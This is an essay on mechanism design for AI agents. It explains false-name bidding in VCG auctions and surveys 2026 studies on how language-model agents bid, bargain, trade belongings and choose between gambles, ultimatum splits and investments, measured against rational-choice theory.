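Suppose two items are for sale. One bidder will pay $100 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, and another will pay $80 for the pair. If both are honest, the first wins and pays $80. But the second could enter under two names, each offering $100 for a different item. The central program gives one item to each name because those bids total $200. It then charges each name for the value its presence takes from the other participants. Without one of the names, the others could get at most $100 of value, and with it they still get $100, through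 the other name. Each name therefore pays nothing, and the second bidder gets both items for free even though the first valued them more.

Reputation systems have the same weakness. An agent that takes payment and never delivers will collect bad reviews, but it can return under a new identity with a clean record. A marketplace can discourage this by making newcomers pay a deposit or trade on poor terms until they have proved themselves, but this also burdens honest newcomers. People can use false names too, but a program can create thousands of them.

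Critics have long objected that mechanism design is too idealised because its theorems assume participants who understand the rules, know what they want and have no dealings outside the mechanism. Parkes and Wellman reply that designers can build the rules from scratch online. That is a good answer within one platform, but is limited when people can use several. Each advertising exchange wrote its own rules, but none could stop website owners from comparing it with the others.

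### Markets of AI agents

Researchers can use language models to test whether actual machines report truthfully when that is optimal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 single-item, VCG-style auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only once, although its bids were close to its value. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial, so these small deviations from truthful bidding did not affect the allocation. They would matter more if two bidders' values were nearly equal.

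In a separate bargaining task, Albayaydh and Zhao replaced free conversation with a fixed sequence of offers and responses. Every negotiation then ended in agreement, compared with about 97% for one model and 93% for the other in free conversation. They also made both models' outcomes more consistent by adding software that checked each message against the rules before the other agent received it, a filter that human negotiators would be unlikely to accept.

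The theory also assumes that an agent knows what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each person's agent, which ran on Claude, then pitched, haggled and made deals with the others on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent represented them.

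The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, though with ten books, and so 45 pairs, the average agent got only about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. The agents traded well with the information they had. Missing information about their owners limited the results more than poor trading did.

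A strategy-proof rule would not have solved this problem. If an owner values a camera at $80 but the agent mistakenly thinks the value is $90 and honestly bids that amount, the agent can end up paying $85. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that such errors may cancel out in a large market if they are independent, but prices could stop reflecting what people want if many agents share a bias. It also describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter to a match, even small errors in the clones make it better to meet two people in person than to search an unlimited population of clones.

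The obvious remedy is to tell the agent more, but a bargaining agent needs information that its owner would not want the other side to have. Varian warned that a seller who learns the most a buyer would pay can charge exactly that. He noted that records of past behaviour can reveal this maximum even if the agent keeps the current figure secret.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, measured what happens when traders learn each other's values and costs. In one of their markets, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid covered the asking price. When agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, they achieved 94.6% of the possible gains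 from trade. When they knew the exact figures, they achieved 64.1%. Agents running on Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Agents who knew the exact figures pushed for better terms, and profitable trades failed because buyers offered less than sellers asked.

The midpoint rule encourages this. A buyer who values an item at $60 and faces an asking price of $40 pays $50 if it bids truthfully, but only $45 if it bids $50. The buyer therefore lacks the protection Varian had in mind, a rule that makes honesty safe. More information sometimes helped, though. When pairs of agents bartered two kinds of goods, exact figures instead of rankings raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8%.

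Bargaining also rewards owners for having a better agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the predecessor of the book experiment, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel versions, Anthropic randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

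A strategy-proof rule would leave much less room for such differences. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid up the price. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. In a second-price auction with no minimum price, the buyers' bids would have determined the price, whichever model was selling.

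## Do today's AI models fit rational-choice theory better than people do?

In 2015 Parkes and Wellman had in mind agents that people design to optimise. Walverine calculated competitive prices, and the poker programs approached an equilibrium, because their programmers built them to do so. Developers instead train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, most of it by human writers, and then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. They also train reasoning models to solve problems step by step. None of this explicitly trains a model to maximise expected utility, and a model that learns from human writing might also pick up human habits of choice.

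### Choosing between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They cite the 2015 article for the traditional view that a machine should maximise expected utility or payoff. Their benchmark was an ideal agent that always takes the option with the better average payoff. They used three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
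|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The payoff maximiser chooses A, A and B. Each pair also had a version in which the same sums were losses, which reverses the maximiser's choices. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. Some questions stated the odds, while others gave only a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes of each gamble. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

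They then calculated the correlation between each model's choices and the maximiser's across the questions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.86 and 1. The leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored below 0.5, and people scored 0.14.

The conversational models did not simply copy people, though. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human answers most closely, at only 0.42. Conversational models often changed their choice when the two options swapped places or when gains became losses. People did this much less and were more like the reasoning models in that respect. Lists of past outcomes also moved the conversational models well away from the maximiser and people slightly towards it.

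Ge and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing conversational and reasoning versions of the same model, which some developers publish. The version trained in mathematical reasoning was consistently closer to the maximiser. This is plausible, because anyone who treats these gambles as arithmetic problems will multiply the odds by the prizes, compare the results and get the maximiser's answer. The finding is weaker evidence of what a model would do when the odds and prizes aren't stated.

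The figure for people probably exaggerates their irrationality. The gambles resemble ones that psychologists devised to show where people depart from the theory, and Ge and colleagues say this probably explains the low score.

The benchmark is also stricter than rationality requires. Take someone whose utility is the square root of the sum won, like the cautious camera owner. In the second pair, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √5,000, or about 56.6, and the certain $3,500 about 59.2. In the first pair, A is worth 3.30 and B about 3.33. This person follows expected utility exactly but would choose B in all three pairs of gains, disagreeing with the maximiser twice. Risk aversion could account for part of the low scores, but it can't explain why a model would choose differently because the options had swapped places.

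### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reached a result that seems to conflict with this one. They put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models from 2022 to 2024, 100 times each. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one. The other six were about preferences, including attitudes to risk and to delay. These are the results for the most advanced model in each family:

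| Model | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Newer and larger models tended to be more rational about beliefs and less rational about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions rationally, while its successor answered ten. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one preference question, while Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On a question based on Ellsberg's urn, all four models in the table gave the human answer every time.

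Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. In one of the preference questions, the respondent receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In a second scenario, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain in the first and gamble in the second.

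Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational if it took the certain option both times. But both options pay $1,500 on average, so an agent maximising its average payoff would have no preference. If it tossed a coin each time, it would give the typical human pair of answers in a quarter of cases. A cautious, consistent agent would be scored as fully rational here but would lose marks on Ge and colleagues' second gamble. The scoring can't fully explain the results, however, because GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human pair of answers in all 100 attempts.

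The choice of models probably matters more. The two studies have no models in common, and Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models. Their models are like the conversational ones in Ge and colleagues' study, for which human-like choices are less surprising. Ge and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more like people than smaller ones were, though the larger models were also closer to the payoff maximiser. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an economist's proposal for testing AI systems, cites further evidence that reasoning makes the difference. In the study it cites, Tak and colleagues tested language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and found widespread violations, but models that used more reasoning tokens did substantially better.

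The questions differed too. Bini and colleagues used well-known experiments, while Ge and colleagues altered theirs to make it less likely that models had memorised them. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but for a puzzle about preferences they focus on what most people choose. A model that reproduced its training text could therefore look rational about beliefs and human about preferences.

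Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that training on human ratings makes a model's preferences more human. One of their results fits the textbook explanation better. They gave the models a summary of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's findings on human choice and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points on the three questions they tested. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share by about 4 points across all the preference questions.

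### Sharing a sum of money

The ultimatum game, unlike a gamble, involves two people. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this should offer as little as possible. But people typically offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

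In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both parts, for sums from $10 to $10,000. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
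| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the theory's prediction for players who care only about money. Mistral and the smaller Llama offered more than half on average, which people rarely do.

Generosity alone doesn't make these models irrational, because a utility function can include the other player's welfare. Suppose a proposer's utility is

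U = √(own share) + w × √(other player's share)

where w is the weight it gives to the other player. Ignoring the risk of rejection, its best offer is the fraction w²/(1 + w²) of the total. With w at 0 it offers nothing, and with w at 1 it offers half. With w at 1.45 it offers about 68%, the smaller Llama's average. A responder who rejects a low offer may likewise be rational if it dislikes unfairness more than it values the money.

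A very low offer, however, makes the most money only if the responder accepts it, as the textbook predicts. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people would reject anything below 25%, so a proposer who wants only money should offer exactly 25%. When GPT-5 mini advised one person playing against another, it suggested far less. On this assumption, its advice would have cost the person about 92% of the money available.

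How a model's offers change with the situation is more informative than their average size. The DeepSeek model offered about 27 percentage points more to people than to AIs, which makes sense if it expected people to reject low offers. The larger Llama gave away about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. A model that put its user's interests ahead of its own might do the same. Gemma's offers are harder to explain, since it offered people about 24 points less than it offered AIs.

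The models' stated reasons suggest that some of the generosity was a miscalculation. The models usually presented a large offer as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, though a much smaller offer would also very likely succeed. Some models also described a generous split as an equilibrium, which it is not if the players care only about money. Araujo and Uhlig warn, however, that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its offer.

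### Consistent preferences

Maximising money is only one possible goal, and researchers can test whether an agent's choices are consistent without knowing which goal they serve.

Suppose a program has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left for more fruit. The first purchase implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. If more fruit is better, no utility function can explain both purchases.

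The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, some utility function explains them all. He also devised an index of how serious the contradictions are. It is 1 for consistent purchases and 0.8 for the fruit buyer, whose contradiction disappears only if its budget is treated as a fifth smaller. Andrews reports that in a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on choices about risk, time, food, and sharing with others, which was better than people did in comparable experiments. Each choice involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so tests with more of both might reveal more contradictions. Andrews also points out that a model could pass every such test while pursuing a terrible goal.

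Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent's owner money. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it holds what it started with and has less money.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for such cycles in 12 models. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. No model preferred an investment that was worse on both counts. Scores for avoiding cycles ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

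The models did worse when the presentation changed. When offered two identical investments, nine of the 12 strongly favoured one letter label over the other, a bias that could tip a close decision between different investments. Adding a clearly inferior third investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though this would alter its choice only when it was nearly indifferent between them. Buchanan and Foster averaged the results over both orders of the options before testing for cycles, so a user who asks only once may get less consistent answers than the scores suggest.

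All 12 models were risk averse, to different degrees. They would therefore score lower if judged against a payoff maximiser, even where their choices were consistent. Developers can change this default caution. Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards several chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched them closely.

Whether models are more consistent than people depends on the kind of consistency. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites evidence that larger and newer models have more stable preferences than smaller and older ones. It also cites a study in which language models were more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer a choice.

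Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested newer models on a task an agent must do to shop for someone. They described a person's tastes to the model and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate conversations, they showed the model two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

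The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model judges that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and the actual prices are $350 and $280. The traveller would gain $50 from the first flight and $20 from the second, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead answers that the flights would be equally attractive if the second cost $10 more, its two judgments favour different flights.

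Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine sets, one for each combination of a product and a description of a person. For Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, no single utility function could reproduce the average answers in any of the nine sets. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they could rule out such a function in four of the sets.

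They measured the size of the problem by finding the utility function that best fit each set of answers and calculating how far the answers were from it. For flights and apartments, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price, depending on the model. For hotels it was between 18.9% and 44.9%, but the hotel questions were structured differently, so the comparison is rough. The two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in six of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and in one for GPT-5.5.

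These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own choices are inconsistent. The distinction may matter little for an agent that acts for an owner, as in Project Swap, since it could buy different things depending on how it was asked about the same owner. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent, which is doubtful for someone on a tight budget choosing an apartment. Ford and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, whose answers about what they would pay also shift with the wording.
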